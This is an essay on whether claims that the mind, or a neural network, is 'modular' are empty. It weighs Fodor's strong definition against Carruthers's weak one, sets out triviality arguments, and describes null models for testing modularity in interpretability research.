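# Are modularity claims empty? Weak definitions of "module" in cognitive science and in neural network interpretability

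## What is a module, and when is a claim about modules empty?

In cognitive science, a module is a specialised part of the mind that is in some way distinct from the rest. Psychologists have proposed modules for seeing colour, recognising faces, understanding speech, estimating number and working out what other people are thinking. Interpretability researchers, who study how artificial neural networks (the learning programs behind today's AI systems) arrive at their outputs, have borrowed the word. Some report that networks contain modules, or smaller units that they call circuits.

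Critics in both fields complain that people now use "module" so loosely that nearly anything with parts has modules, or that the methods for finding modules would find them anywhere. If they are right, "the mind is modular" is an empty claim, because we learn nothing from it about the mind that we did not know before we looked. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which of several definitions of "module" we use. The philosopher Richard Samuels explains in *Modularity* (2026) that researchers with different aims have picked out different sorts of component as important and called them all modules.

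The philosopher Peter Carruthers illustrates the everyday idea of a module with a hi-fi system in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*. The owner can buy the tape deck without the CD player, the tape deck will work without it, and better speakers can replace the old pair without changing anything else. A clock radio also receives, amplifies and plays sound, but it is built on one circuit board and nobody can buy its amplifier separately. Each hi-fi unit has all the features of a module, since it has its own box and its own job, and when it breaks the others mostly keep working. In a brain, a system may have some of these features without the others. Two systems might have different jobs but share the same tissue, or sit in different places but be useless without each other. Much of the argument about modules is about which features to require.

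### Fodor's modules

Most of the current debate goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which lists nine features that certain mental systems tend to share. With glosses and examples that follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), they are:

1. Domain specificity: the system deals with a narrow subject matter, such as colour or the grammar of sentences.
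2. Mandatory operation: it runs whenever the right input arrives. A native speaker of English cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility: the person is not conscious of the steps between input and output, and cannot report them.
4. Fast processing: it finishes in about half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: while it processes its input, it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind.
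6. Shallow outputs: its results are cheap to compute and fairly general. It might classify something as a dog or a chair, but not as a proton.
7. Fixed neural architecture: it has its own circuitry in the brain.
8. Characteristic breakdowns: an injury can impair it and spare most other abilities, as in people who lose the ability to recognise faces.
9. Characteristic development: it matures on a regular schedule. Children everywhere produce single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24.

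Fodor did not offer this as a strict definition. He used "modular" to mean modular "to some interesting extent", so a system can have most of the features, have them to different degrees, and still qualify. The features also differ in importance. Encapsulation is close to essential, and it helps explain some of the others, because a system that consults little information can be quick and its outputs will tend to require little computation. This makes the notion vague, but a vague term can still be informative, as "tall" is when we hear it used of a stranger.

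The standard illustration of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two horizontal lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that splay outwards. The line with the splayed fins looks longer, even to a viewer who has measured both lines and wants the illusion to stop. The visual process that estimates the lengths does not use the viewer's belief that they are equal. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compares this with a blink. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you will blink, however certain you are that the friend would never hurt you. Vision is much more sophisticated than a blink, since it has to infer the layout of a scene from a pattern of light, but on Fodor's view it is similarly cut off from most of what the viewer knows.

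People differ in how strongly they see the illusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports findings from the 1960s that some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari were nearly immune to it. These findings count against the view that the visual system is fixed at birth, because they suggest that childhood surroundings help to shape it. They don't count against encapsulation, since nobody in these studies stopped seeing the illusion as a result of coming to believe that the lines were equal.

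Fodor also describes a module more exactly, as a special-purpose computer with its own database. It can use only its current input and what is in the database, and at least some of what the person knows is in neither. The restriction to input and database is the more important condition, because without it a process that consulted nine tenths of a person's knowledge would count as a module.

Domain specificity, which is easily confused with encapsulation, restricts which inputs a system can process. Encapsulation restricts what other information the system can consult while processing them. A system that responds only to faces but draws on everything its owner knows about the people in view would be domain specific but unencapsulated. Carruthers describes nearly the reverse case, a simple planner that accepts beliefs on any subject but can only chain if-then statements together until it reaches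 an action that is possible here and now.

Psychology has an older version of this distinction. On the traditional view, the mind has general faculties such as memory and judgement, and people use the same judgement to weigh parcels and to settle lawsuits. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, rejected this division. He believed in separate powers for music, mathematics and the like, each with its own memory and judgement. Fodor calls the traditional faculties horizontal and Gall's vertical, and Fodor's own modules are vertical. Horizontal faculties are still specialised in one sense, because memory does a different job from judgement, but each does its job for every subject.

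Claims as specific as Fodor's can be false, and some psychologists think his is. In one experiment from 1970, listeners heard sentences in which a cough covered the first sound of a word. They heard "wheel" when the sentence was about an "-eel" on an axle, and "peel" when the "-eel" was on an orange. The meaning of a later word seems to have changed what they heard, which should not happen if speech perception is sealed off from general knowledge. Fodor sets three conditions for a real counterexample. The information must come from outside the module's own database. It must affect perception itself, and not just the judgement a person makes afterwards. The system involved must also be the one people use in normal conditions, because a listener may fall back on guesswork when the signal is poor. The cough experiment might well fail this third condition.

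These conditions are reasonable, but they leave a defender a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a module's input. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba" tend to hear "da", so sight seems to affect hearing. A defender can reply that the speech module always took in both sight and sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this reply as fair, but points out that it will not work everywhere. When a single flash comes with two beeps, people report two flashes, and there is no plausible system specialised for combining flashes with beeps. If defenders enlarged the module after every awkward result, no experiment could count against encapsulation, and even Fodor's demanding claim would become empty.

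### Why central systems need a weaker definition

Fodor claims that input systems, by which he means perception and the understanding of language, are modular, but that central systems, which determine what a person believes and decides to do, are not.

Fodor argues that central systems, which form our beliefs, are not modules. Suppose you want to know whether your neighbour is at home. Her car is in the drive, but you remember that she cycles to work in summer, that it is a public holiday, and that last week she mentioned a sick aunt. Almost anything you know might matter, and you cannot say in advance what will. Fodor calls this property isotropy, and he takes science as the clearest case because in principle a fact about botany could bear on a question in astronomy. He adds that how well a belief is supported depends on the whole body of one's beliefs, since we prefer hypotheses that are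 simple and that leave most of our other opinions unchanged. He calls this property "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Modules are encapsulated, which means that each can use only the information in its own small database, so a module could not form beliefs in this way.

The argument requires only that ordinary thought range too widely for a small fixed database to be enough, which is hard to deny. This can be true even though a person wondering about a neighbour is less thorough than scientists, who work in large communities over many years. It is also hard to deny that wide access to information is in tension with encapsulation, since this is close to true by definition.

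So anyone who wants central systems to be modular has one good option left, dropping encapsulation from the definition. Defenders of massive modularity, the thesis that the mind is modular throughout, have mostly done so. Carruthers wrote in a 2006 book that if the thesis is to be at all plausible, "by 'module' we cannot mean 'Fodor-module'". *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, also by Carruthers, recommends adopting whatever notion of a module the main arguments for massive modularity support, and that notion is weaker than Fodor's. This change of definition does not affect Fodor's own argument. A mind could be massively modular in the new sense while its central systems were as unencapsulated as Fodor said, and the two sides would then disagree only about the word "module".

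Once encapsulation has gone, it is hard to know where to stop. The definitions in use run roughly from strong to weak as follows:

- Fodorian module: a system with most of the nine features, encapsulation above all.
- Domain-specific system: a system that handles only a narrow range of inputs or subject matter, whatever information it consults.
- Functionally specialised system: a system with a particular job, which for evolutionary psychologists such as Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban means a job that natural selection shaped it to do.
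- Dissociable component: a part that can fail or go missing while most of the rest keeps working.
- Mere part: anything inside the system that one can pick out and name.

The order is only approximate. A functionally specialised system need not be dissociable, because two systems can have separate jobs but share so much machinery that no injury would remove just one. But definitions further down the list generally cover more systems and so give less information about each. Near the bottom, the definitions differ only slightly. In *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, the philosopher Robert Wilson (2008) objects that "component", and even Carruthers's "dissociable functional component", are not much different from "part", and that a thesis of modularity should mean more than that the mind has a great many parts.

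### Three ways for a claim to be empty

The worry that such claims are empty is older than the word "module". Faculty psychology, which explained mental life by powers such as will, memory and reason, faced it for centuries. John Locke remarked that one might as well say that the singing faculty sings and the dancing faculty dances. Molière mocked the same kind of explanation with a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Samuels separates two complaints. One is that "faculty" is only a placeholder for a cause that nobody has found yet. The other, worse complaint is that nobody ever supplies the details, so the explanation only redescribes what it was meant to explain, as when people are said to reason because they have a faculty of reason.

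Fodor thought this objection overrated. A person can add 1 and 1, 1 and 2, 1 and 3 and so on without end, and presumably a single arithmetical faculty accounts for all of it, so there are far fewer faculties than abilities. A list of faculties is a theory about what causes the abilities, and two psychologists can agree completely about what people can do but disagree about which mechanisms are responsible. Fodor also saw nothing wrong with identifying a mechanism by its effects, so that the language faculty is whatever normally causes people to be able to speak.

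This is a good reply, but it means that all the content of a claim about faculties has to come from what the psychologist adds, such as that the mechanism for language is separate from the one for arithmetic, or that general knowledge cannot affect the language mechanism. Fodor himself says that it would be a bad idea to posit one faculty for each ability and leave it at that. Computational psychology is better equipped to add this content than the older tradition was, as Samuels notes, because a researcher can state which function a system computes, by what steps, and with what representations.

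A psychologist who doesn't give such details may make a claim that is true by definition. If "language module" means whatever it is in people that lets them speak, then every speaker has one and no brain scan could show otherwise. Stronger definitions can have the same problem. If everything a system consulted counted as input, no system would use anything beyond its input and its own database, so every system would be encapsulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this by not counting what a system looks up while it works as input. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski (2008), in *When Weak Modularity Is Robust Enough?*, finds a similar problem with domain specificity. Any physical computer reacts to some kinds of input and not to others. If that is enough for a restricted domain, then all computers have one, including those that nobody would call modular.

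Other claims are true of nearly every complex system, though not by definition. Suppose a module is any part that contributes to what the whole can do. A thunderstorm is then modular, because its updraughts, downdraughts and ice crystals each contribute to the rain and the lightning. A perfectly uniform block of glass might not be modular, so calling the mind modular in this sense does rule something out, but it tells us only that the mind is unlike such a block. Miłkowski makes this objection to the weak definition in Carruthers's 2006 book, arguing that any system with many active parts counts as massively modular unless the definition's defenders say more about what counts as a function.

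A claim about modules can also be empty because the method used to find them cannot return a negative result. Miłkowski imagines a researcher who counts a module for every ability that one can describe. The ability to learn to write with a black ballpoint pen differs slightly from the ability to learn to write with a white one, since the black pen is harder to find in a dark room. The researcher therefore reports two modules, and could keep adding modules by describing more abilities. Programs that sort things into groups can have the same weakness. A program told to find five clusters in the positions of raindrops on a pavement will return five, even if the raindrops fell at random.

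A method that finds modules in every system is a separate problem from a weak definition, and a stricter definition will not necessarily fix it. Even if the researcher defines "module" well and the system does contain modules, the method's finding is not evidence of them, because it would have found modules anyway. Researchers would have a reason to trust the method if they tested it on a system without modules and it found none.

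### The terms for neural networks

This kind of check is much easier to run on an artificial neural network than on a brain, because researchers can read every number inside the network and change any of them. A neuron in such a network is a very small calculation. It takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and applies a simple rule f:

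output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The rule may be as simple as "replace a negative number with zero". The weights w₁ to wₙ set how strongly each input counts and in which direction.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest design each layer takes its inputs from the one before. A layer's activation vector is the list of its neurons' outputs for a given input. If the layer has a thousand neurons, the vector has a thousand numbers, and we can treat it as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A researcher may look for a module among the neurons themselves or among directions in this space, and a single direction can involve every neuron in the layer to some degree.

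Nobody assigns the neurons their jobs. Training begins with random weights. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. Whether parts with separate jobs form during training is therefore an open question for each network. If every neuron in a layer receives every output of the previous layer, the layout doesn't isolate any group of neurons from the others, so any encapsulation must come from the weights.

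Researchers often use ablation to find out what a part of a neural network does. They overwrite some of the network's activity, for instance by setting a group of neurons to zero, and check which abilities suffer. Neuropsychologists have long reasoned in a similar way from brain injuries, especially when each of two patients has lost an ability that the other kept. Interpretability researchers call a small set of components and the connections between them a circuit when they can trace a behaviour to it.

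A null model is a comparison system that lacks the structure one is looking for. For the raindrops, it would be a scatter of points that a computer placed at random. If the random points form clusters just as tight as those on the pavement, the clusters on the pavement are unremarkable. For a trained network, two obvious null models are an untrained network of the same design, which still has its random starting weights, and a shuffled network, made by randomly rearranging the trained weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys any pattern they formed. If a modularity measure gives the trained network and the shuffled one the same score, that score is no evidence that training built any modules.

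## Is every system with working parts modular on the weakest definition?

Carruthers has defended massive modularity more fully than anyone else, using one of the weakest definitions of "module", so if any modularity claims are empty, his should be.

### How the definition became weaker

The chapter with the hi-fi example starts from what Carruthers calls the weakest and loosest everyday sense of "module", an "isolable functional sub-component". A company is modular in this sense if its units work independently and do different jobs. This is only a starting point, and Carruthers expects real modules to have further features, in particular to process their inputs without using most of the information stored elsewhere in the mind. He also allows that a module may be a clumsy assembly of smaller modules, and that two modules may share parts, because new systems evolve out of old ones, as penguins'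 flippers evolved from wings.

In his 2006 book, *The Architecture of the Mind*, Carruthers drops most of Fodor's nine features of modules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he keeps five near the start of the book, then gives up three of those about fifty pages later.

| Fodor's feature | Near the start of the book | Fifty pages later |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | kept for all or almost all modules | dropped |
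| Mandatory operation | kept | dropped |
| Limited central accessibility | kept | kept |
| Fast processing | dropped | dropped |
| Informational encapsulation | dropped | only a wide-scope version |
| Shallow outputs | dropped | dropped |
| Fixed neural architecture | kept, though the tissue may be scattered | dropped in its strong form, so modules may share parts |
| Characteristic breakdowns | kept, as dissociability | kept |
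| Characteristic development | dropped | dropped |

Some of these removals follow directly from the thesis Carruthers defends. Guillaume Beaulac (2014) points out in *Back to the Fodor-modules* that Fodor called modules fast by comparison with central systems. If central systems are modules too, there are no non-modular systems left for that comparison.

Encapsulation needs more explanation. Carruthers calls Fodor's version narrow-scope and his own version wide-scope, and they differ in where the "not" goes:

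- Narrow-scope: for every piece of information held outside the system, the system cannot use that piece while it works.
- Wide-scope: it is not the case that the system can use every piece of information held outside it while it works.

Suppose a person has a million beliefs stored outside some system. If the system can consult none of them, it is encapsulated in both senses. If it can consult 999,999, it is still encapsulated in the wide-scope sense, and it fails only if it can consult all million. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected in 2006 that such systems are unencapsulated as Fodor used the word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls the label somewhat misleading. Carruthers expects real modules to be cut off from most outside information, but the wide-scope condition doesn't require this.

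Whether a system is encapsulated in either sense also depends on what counts as its input. Attention can change how the primary visual cortex processes what a person sees. James Woodward and Fiona Cowie, two philosophers who criticise evolutionary psychology, conclude from this that the area is at best encapsulated for some tasks and not for others. Carruthers told them in private that attention should count as one of the area's inputs, which would make the area encapsulated. In *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, Woodward and Cowie reject this as the kind of relabelling that would make every system encapsulated.

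### The triviality argument

Miłkowski's objection that the 2006 definition covers any system with many active parts turns on the word "functional". The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to something that the whole system can do. The heart's function is to pump, on this account, because its pumping contributes to the circulation of the blood, and it doesn't matter how the heart came to be there. With this meaning of "function", the argument runs as follows:

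1. A module is a functional component of a system, and a system is massively modular if it has a great many modules.
2. A component has a function if it plays a causal role that contributes to some capacity of the system.
3. Every causally active part of a system plays such a role.
4. So every causally active part is a module.
5. The brain has a great many causally active parts, such as its neurons and its atoms.
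6. So the brain is massively modular, and so is any other system with many active parts.

Miłkowski's argument for step 3 is something of a trick. He says that each part contributes at least to the system's capacity to contain parts of that kind. Nobody wants to explain that capacity, and Carruthers could fairly exclude it. But step 3 is nearly as plausible without this argument, as the example of an ordinary machine shows.

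A pocket calculator, an example Miłkowski uses elsewhere in his paper, has a keyboard, a processing unit and a display. When someone presses 7, +, 5 and =, the keyboard registers the presses, the processing unit adds the numbers and the display shows 12. Calling these three parts modules is useful because it helps a repairer know where to look. If the keyboard stops working, there is usually no point in taking the display apart.

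But the "7" key also contributes to the calculator's capacity to add 7 and 5. So do the spring under the key, the solder that joins the keyboard to the circuit board, and the copper atoms in the wires. Each has a function according to step 2, and each is therefore a module according to step 4. The calculator has three modules, or a few hundred, or trillions of trillions, depending on how finely we divide it. We have also lost the information that helped the repairer. If a second calculator's keyboard and display shared their wiring, a fault in one would often disable the other. This calculator would still be just as modular as the first under the definition in step 1, because its parts contribute just as much to what it does.

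The steps leave out Carruthers's requirement that components be dissociable as well as functional. Adding it helps a little, because it excludes parts like the connection between the battery and everything else, whose failure stops the whole calculator. But it still includes many parts that nobody would want to count. The calculator still adds without one of the screws in its case, and without the "7" key it can still do every sum that has no 7 in it. Small parts meet the requirement most easily, because the loss of one neuron or one atom leaves nearly everything else working.

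The obvious fix is to require that losing the part makes a noticeable difference. Miłkowski similarly proposes that a brain process belongs to a mental module only if changes in it detectably change what the person can do, so a single human neuron does not qualify, although one might in a very simple animal. He also wants modules to be parts of what Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact much more internally than with one another. Both conditions concern how the system is put together, so a list of its functions is not enough to tell whether it meets them.

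Woodward and Cowie find a similar problem in counting functions. Carruthers gives estimating how many things are in view as an example of a distinct mental function, which we should expect to have its own mechanism. But estimating this number requires picking out objects, which involves finding edges and judging depth, which in turn involves detecting differences in brightness and colour. Most of these abilities also serve other purposes, such as recognising the objects. We could count all this as one module or a dozen. Stipulating that every function has exactly one module would let us multiply modules at will, as with the black and white ballpoint pens.

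The triviality argument therefore works against the definition "functional component", when "function" has Cummins's meaning. It works less well against "dissociable functional component", because that definition excludes some parts. But we learn little from it until someone specifies how large a part must be and how much difference its loss must make.

### Could the weak claim be false?

Carruthers anticipated the charge and replied that even his weakest notion is not trivial when applied to the mind. He says it might have turned out that a person could not lose personal memory while the rest of the mind stayed intact.

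He is right, and the history of memory research supports him. Woodward and Cowie recount that by the 1940s neurophysiologists had concluded that memory is spread over the whole brain. Then surgeons removed much of both temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M. to treat his severe epilepsy. He could still remember much of what had happened to him before the operation, and he could hold new information in mind for a few seconds, but he could not form new long-term memories. Experts had denied that memory has separable parts, and H.M.'s case gave them a reason to change their minds, so the claim that it has such parts is neither true by definition nor true of everything that has parts.

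However, H.M.'s case tested a claim about memory. It posed little threat to massive modularity, the thesis that the mind has a great many dissociable components. If memory had turned out to be inseparable from everything else, a defender could have pointed to vision or language instead. In fact, H.M. lost the ability to form new long-term memories but kept other kinds of memory, so memory turned out to be several things, and a defender can count each of them as a module. To refute the weak thesis, one would have to show that damage anywhere in the brain impaired all abilities about equally.

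Nobody in the present debate rejects the weak thesis. Miłkowski remarks that even a harsh critic of modularity such as Prinz can accept the weak notion, and Woodward and Cowie say that no opponent of modularity doubts that the eye's light receptors are useless for processing sound. The weak thesis could have been false, so it is not empty in the strict sense. But defenders and critics of massive modularity both accept it, so it cannot be what they disagree about.

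### Counting rival theories as modular

Wilson objects to how Carruthers arrived at his definition. Some of Fodor's nine features of modules are incompatible with massive modularity. Central systems use sophisticated concepts, so they could not be modules if modules had to have shallow outputs, and Wilson accepts that anyone who wants to discuss the thesis must drop this requirement. But Carruthers drops other features, such as speed and innateness, only because processes like reasoning and remembering might turn out to lack them. Any of the nine features might turn out to be missing from reasoning, so the same method would remove them all. Wilson calls what would be left "Clayton's modularity", after a non-alcoholic drink sold in Australia as a substitute for alcohol.

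Carruthers's method has some merit, since a charitable reader looks for the version of a thesis most likely to be true. But if we choose the definition of "module" to make the thesis plausible, its plausibility is no longer evidence about the mind.

The weakened definition also changes which theories count in favour of massive modularity. Wilson's example is an account by the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich of how people work out what others are thinking. They hold that people do this with a "motley array of mechanisms". Some of these use a rich body of knowledge about minds, some work by imagining oneself in the other person's place, and some fit neither description. Nichols and Stich avoid calling these mechanisms modules, but Carruthers treats their account as a description of part of a massively modular mind, and suggests that they avoid the word only because they associate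 it with Fodor. His definition allows this, since mechanisms are components.

Carruthers (2008), in *Las heurísticas simples se encuentran con la modularidad masiva*, argues that even SOAR is modular. SOAR is a computer program for making decisions about many kinds of subject, developed by the computer scientist Allen Newell, and it is a standard example of a design without modules. Each of its goals comes with a "frame" of relevant information, and while SOAR works on a goal it can use only what is in the frame. The contents of a frame can change over time, but Carruthers thinks that a system is encapsulated if it can use only what its database holds at that moment. This is reasonable, because a person's language system can learn new irregular verbs, and we would not want to say that it stops being a module each time. He may also be right that SOAR is more restricted than its designers claimed.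 But if SOAR has modules on this definition, it is hard to think of a working program that would not.

A third rival to massive modularity is what Samuels, in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, calls the library model. On this model, as Carruthers describes it in *Moderately massive modularity*, the mind has separate stores of largely innate information about particular subjects, such as physics or other people's minds, but processes all of it with the same general-purpose procedures. Massive modularity instead holds that we have many specialised processors. But if stores of information count as components, the library model is massively modular too, because a person could lose one store and keep the others. Carruthers avoids this result by assuming that modules must contain distinctive processors. That requirement is sensible, but it goes beyond the everyday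 sense in which a module is any isolable part with a function.

### Too weak to be useful

Beaulac makes the milder complaint that the weak definition is uninformative. We learn a few things about a substance from hearing that it is a non-metal, but far more from hearing that it is oxygen. Beaulac thinks "Fodor-module" is the more informative kind of label. He suggests that Fodor's features may occur together because they share a cause, although he admits that nobody has yet found it. Carruthers could keep the label for the systems that fit it, and Beaulac sees no good reason to replace it with one broad word for everything.

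If anything, the comparison with "non-metal" makes the weak definition seem more restrictive than it is. "Non-metal" excludes most chemical elements, since most are metals, whereas Carruthers designed his notion of a module to fit every system in the mind.

Another objection is that the weak definition may pick out the wrong parts of the brain. The philosopher John Zerilli criticises what he calls the "system" module, a notion so soft that almost no finding in neuroscience could count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his conclusion, from a 2020 book, that the only dissociable units in the brain have little in common with the modules that psychologists describe. Many brain regions serve several purposes. An area once thought to be devoted to faces also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area, known for its role in speech, also helps people recognise actions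 and imagine movements. If Zerilli is right, the units that count as dissociable will be small ones that many abilities share, like the screw and the "7" key in the calculator.

This challenges the idea that each module has its own patch of tissue, an idea Carruthers does not hold. Modules that share all their components could still differ in how those components are connected, and Carruthers points out that an injury might break one set of connections and spare the other. The reply is fair, but it means that a defender can no longer locate modules by finding out which pieces of the brain are separable.

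The philosophers Dustin Stokes and Vincent Bergeron present the choice between strong and weak definitions as a dilemma. If modules must be encapsulated, experiments on perception show that perceptual systems are not modules. If modules need not be encapsulated, they explain very little.

Stokes and Bergeron, in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, support the first half of the dilemma partly with an experiment that Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji published in 2006. Levin and Banaji blended photographs to make a face that people could not readily classify as black or white. In one condition, the instructions labelled this face "Black" and showed it next to a clearly white face; in another, they labelled it "White" and showed it next to a clearly black one. Participants then adjusted a grey rectangle until it matched the face on the screen. On a scale with 256 levels,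 the grey they chose was on average about half a level darker than the face when the label had been "Black", and about 16 levels lighter when it had been "White".

Participants could see the face and the rectangle at the same time, so bad memory is unlikely to explain the difference. Stokes and Bergeron also think it implausible that people saw the mismatch and judged the two to be equal anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious about such findings in general. In one study, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of the target's distance than people who had thrown a light one. The effect disappeared in a later study in which people were told to report only how far away the target looked, which suggests that throwing the ball had changed their judgement and not what they saw. So it is too early to say that experiments have refuted encapsulated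 perception. A defender could also limit the claim to the early stages of vision, some of which Stokes and Bergeron agree are probably encapsulated, but the claim would then no longer be about vision as a whole.

The second half of the dilemma matters more here because it concerns the weak definition. A main reason to believe in modules is that they explain why people lose some abilities and keep others. Some patients cannot recognise faces but can still recognise objects, and others have the opposite problem. If faces and objects each have an encapsulated module, damage to just one of them explains each group's problem.

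Now suppose the modules are not encapsulated. Carruthers says in his book that a module for understanding other minds may need to query many other systems, and a module for faces might be similar. A patient could then fail to recognise faces because another system had stopped supplying information that the face module needs. Another patient could fail to recognise objects because a different system had broken down. As Stokes and Bergeron observe, we would see the same pattern of losses even though both modules were intact, so the pattern is no longer a good reason to believe in those modules.

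The weak thesis still has some evidence. These patients lost one ability and kept the other, so something in them must be separable. But we can no longer infer from the injury that the separable things are a system for faces and a system for objects, which is what the theorist wanted to know.

### Does the word matter?

In a second reply, which Wilson reports from the 2006 book, Carruthers says it doesn't matter much whether we call these systems modules, because what matters is the detailed account of how the mind works. Wilson agrees that the detailed proposals deserve attention, but he objects that Carruthers can't treat the label as unimportant while defending a thesis called massive modularity. He thinks Carruthers should say what that thesis is.

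The detailed proposals can be tested. Carruthers describes experiments in which researchers let a rat see where food is in a rectangular enclosure, disorient it, and put it back. The rat then searches equally often in the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one, where the long and short walls meet in the same way. A strong scent or a pattern on one wall would show which corner was right, but the disoriented rat does not use these cues, although rats can use them at other times. Children under about six do the same in a room with one brightly coloured wall. Adults use the colour unless they have to repeat speech aloud while they search. Following a complicated rhythm does not have the same effect. Carruthers takes this as evidence that people use language to combine information from systems that otherwise cannot share it.

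Any of these results could have come out differently, so the account they support is not empty. The results support the existence of a system that can use the shape of a room but not the colour of its walls, which is a fairly strong claim about encapsulation. But they give us no reason to believe that the mind consists of modules in the weaker sense, because they would be just as interesting if most of the mind had no modules at all.

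Given the weakness of the general thesis, the philosopher David Villena suggests that we value massive modularity as a way of generating hypotheses about the mind rather than as a description of it. The thesis can be useful in this way even if it has little content, provided that the hypotheses it leads people to are specific.

One can also defend Carruthers by saying that his official definition is not the one he uses. Miłkowski takes this view. He notices that the book counts only stable and recurring processes, that it appeals to brain injuries, and that it compares human abilities with those of other species. From these habits he reconstructs a stricter definition, according to which a mental module is a subsystem that

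- occurs throughout a species;
- carries out a computation that we can specify;
- has a basis in lower-level processes, such as those of neurons;
- plays a specific role in the mind and in behaviour; and
- develops and becomes active on a certain schedule.

This definition excludes atoms and screws, but Miłkowski worries that it may still admit too much. For example, people gossip in every culture, they probably start at a certain age, and something in their brains enables them to do it. He thinks we could claim there is a gossip module only if we could state what it takes as input, what representations and procedures it uses, and where its output goes, and could also find a relatively isolated mechanism in the brain that does all this. Otherwise gossip is just a capacity that probably depends on many modules together.

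These conditions make a claim about a module informative but very hard to support. Miłkowski concedes that no existing account of a mental module comes close to meeting the requirement for a full computational description. If Carruthers is defending this thesis, he needs much more than evidence that the mind has many separable parts. He would also require different modules to have at least partly different histories of natural selection, which raises the separate question of how anyone could find out whether they do.

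### What the arguments for massive modularity would show

Since Carruthers wants the definition to follow from the arguments, we can ask which definition each of them would justify if it were sound.

Carruthers's argument from design begins with Herbert Simon's story of two watchmakers. One builds each watch a piece at a time, and an interruption may force him to start again. The other makes small assemblies and then joins them, so he loses much less work when interrupted. Carruthers argues that complex living things must likewise have evolved from components that natural selection could alter one at a time without disrupting the rest. He concludes that the mind, being complex and a product of evolution, probably has such components too.

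If the argument is sound, it shows that the mind consists of parts that can change separately and that work more or less independently. This is a stronger condition than merely being a part. The calculator with shared wiring would fail it, because nobody could redesign its keyboard without redesigning its display. But the argument does not support domain specificity or either kind of encapsulation. It may not even support the other feature that Carruthers kept to the end, that a module's inner workings are inaccessible to other systems. He reasons that if one system could inspect the workings of another, changing the second would require changing the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a monitoring system might work in the same way whatever it was monitoring. A security camera in a factory does not need adjusting each time the factory installs a new machine.

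Woodward and Cowie doubt that the argument is sound. Natural selection cannot easily change the number of a person's lungs, because the genes and developmental processes that give us two lungs also make the rest of the body symmetrical. Some features of the brain may be similarly hard to change separately. Across species, the sizes of different brain structures vary together predictably, which suggests that selection cannot simply enlarge the region for one ability without changing the others. This objection is a problem for Carruthers, but it also shows that "separately modifiable" has some content, since biologists can find out that a trait does not meet this condition.

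A system with one of the features on Fodor's list need not have the others. Woodward and Cowie give the macaque visual system as an example. A well-known diagram divides the monkey's visual cortex into 32 areas, which differ in what they respond to and are probably separable to some degree. Researchers had traced connections between 197 of the 496 possible pairs of areas, or about 40 percent, and most of the connections seem to run in both directions. If these areas are modules because they do different jobs and can be damaged separately, they still constantly exchange information. Evidence that they are separable is therefore not evidence that they are encapsulated, and Woodward and Cowie complain that evolutionary psychologists often move from a thin notion of a module to a thick one in this way.

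Carruthers's other main argument is about how long thinking takes. Suppose that before accepting a new belief you had to check that it was consistent with all your other beliefs, by going through every combination of true and false. With only 138 beliefs, there would be 2¹³⁸ combinations. Carruthers cites a calculation that even if you could check each one in the time light takes to cross a proton, you would not have finished after 20 billion years. He argues that the mind works by computation and that its computations have to finish in a reasonable time, which they can do only if each system is unable to use some of the information held elsewhere. He concludes that every system in the mind is encapsulated in the wide-scope sense, and that the mind is probably massively modular.

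Even if every step before the last is right, the argument establishes only wide-scope encapsulation, which a system with access to 999,999 beliefs out of a million would have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the last step is also doubtful. Perhaps all modules must be encapsulated in this sense, but it does not follow that everything encapsulated in this sense is a module.

Samuels objects to the step before it. To finish in time, a system must avoid consulting everything, but it can still be able to consult any particular thing. A person with a dictionary can look up any word in it without reading the whole book. A mind might manage this with simple rules of thumb. If someone asks which of two German cities is larger and you have heard of only one, choosing that one works quite well and takes hardly any information. Carruthers accepts that work on such rules undermines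 the tractability argument for modules as philosophers usually understand them. He responds by revising the notion of a module again, and Beaulac accordingly lists frugality among the features of modules in Carruthers's 2006 book.

Frugality rules out a mind that checks all its beliefs against one another, but it does not determine how many systems the mind has or whether they are specialised. A single general-purpose reasoner that could consult anything the person knew, but usually stopped after looking at a few relevant facts, would also be frugal.

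## Does defining modules by their evolved function make the claim testable?

The triviality argument works because, in Cummins's sense, any part that contributes to something the whole can do has a function. Evolutionary psychologists, who use the theory of natural selection to work out which mechanisms the mind contains, use "function" more narrowly, to mean the effect for which natural selection favoured a part. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise that is useful to doctors, but only the pumping is its function, because only the pumping helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.

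### Modules as products of natural selection

*Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) defines a module as a mechanism that natural selection has specialised for some information-processing job, and whose inputs we can describe formally. The definition has no checklist of features, so whether a module is fast, automatic or encapsulated depends on its job. Modules can differ from one another, just as the skin and the liver have little in common except that each is specialised for something.

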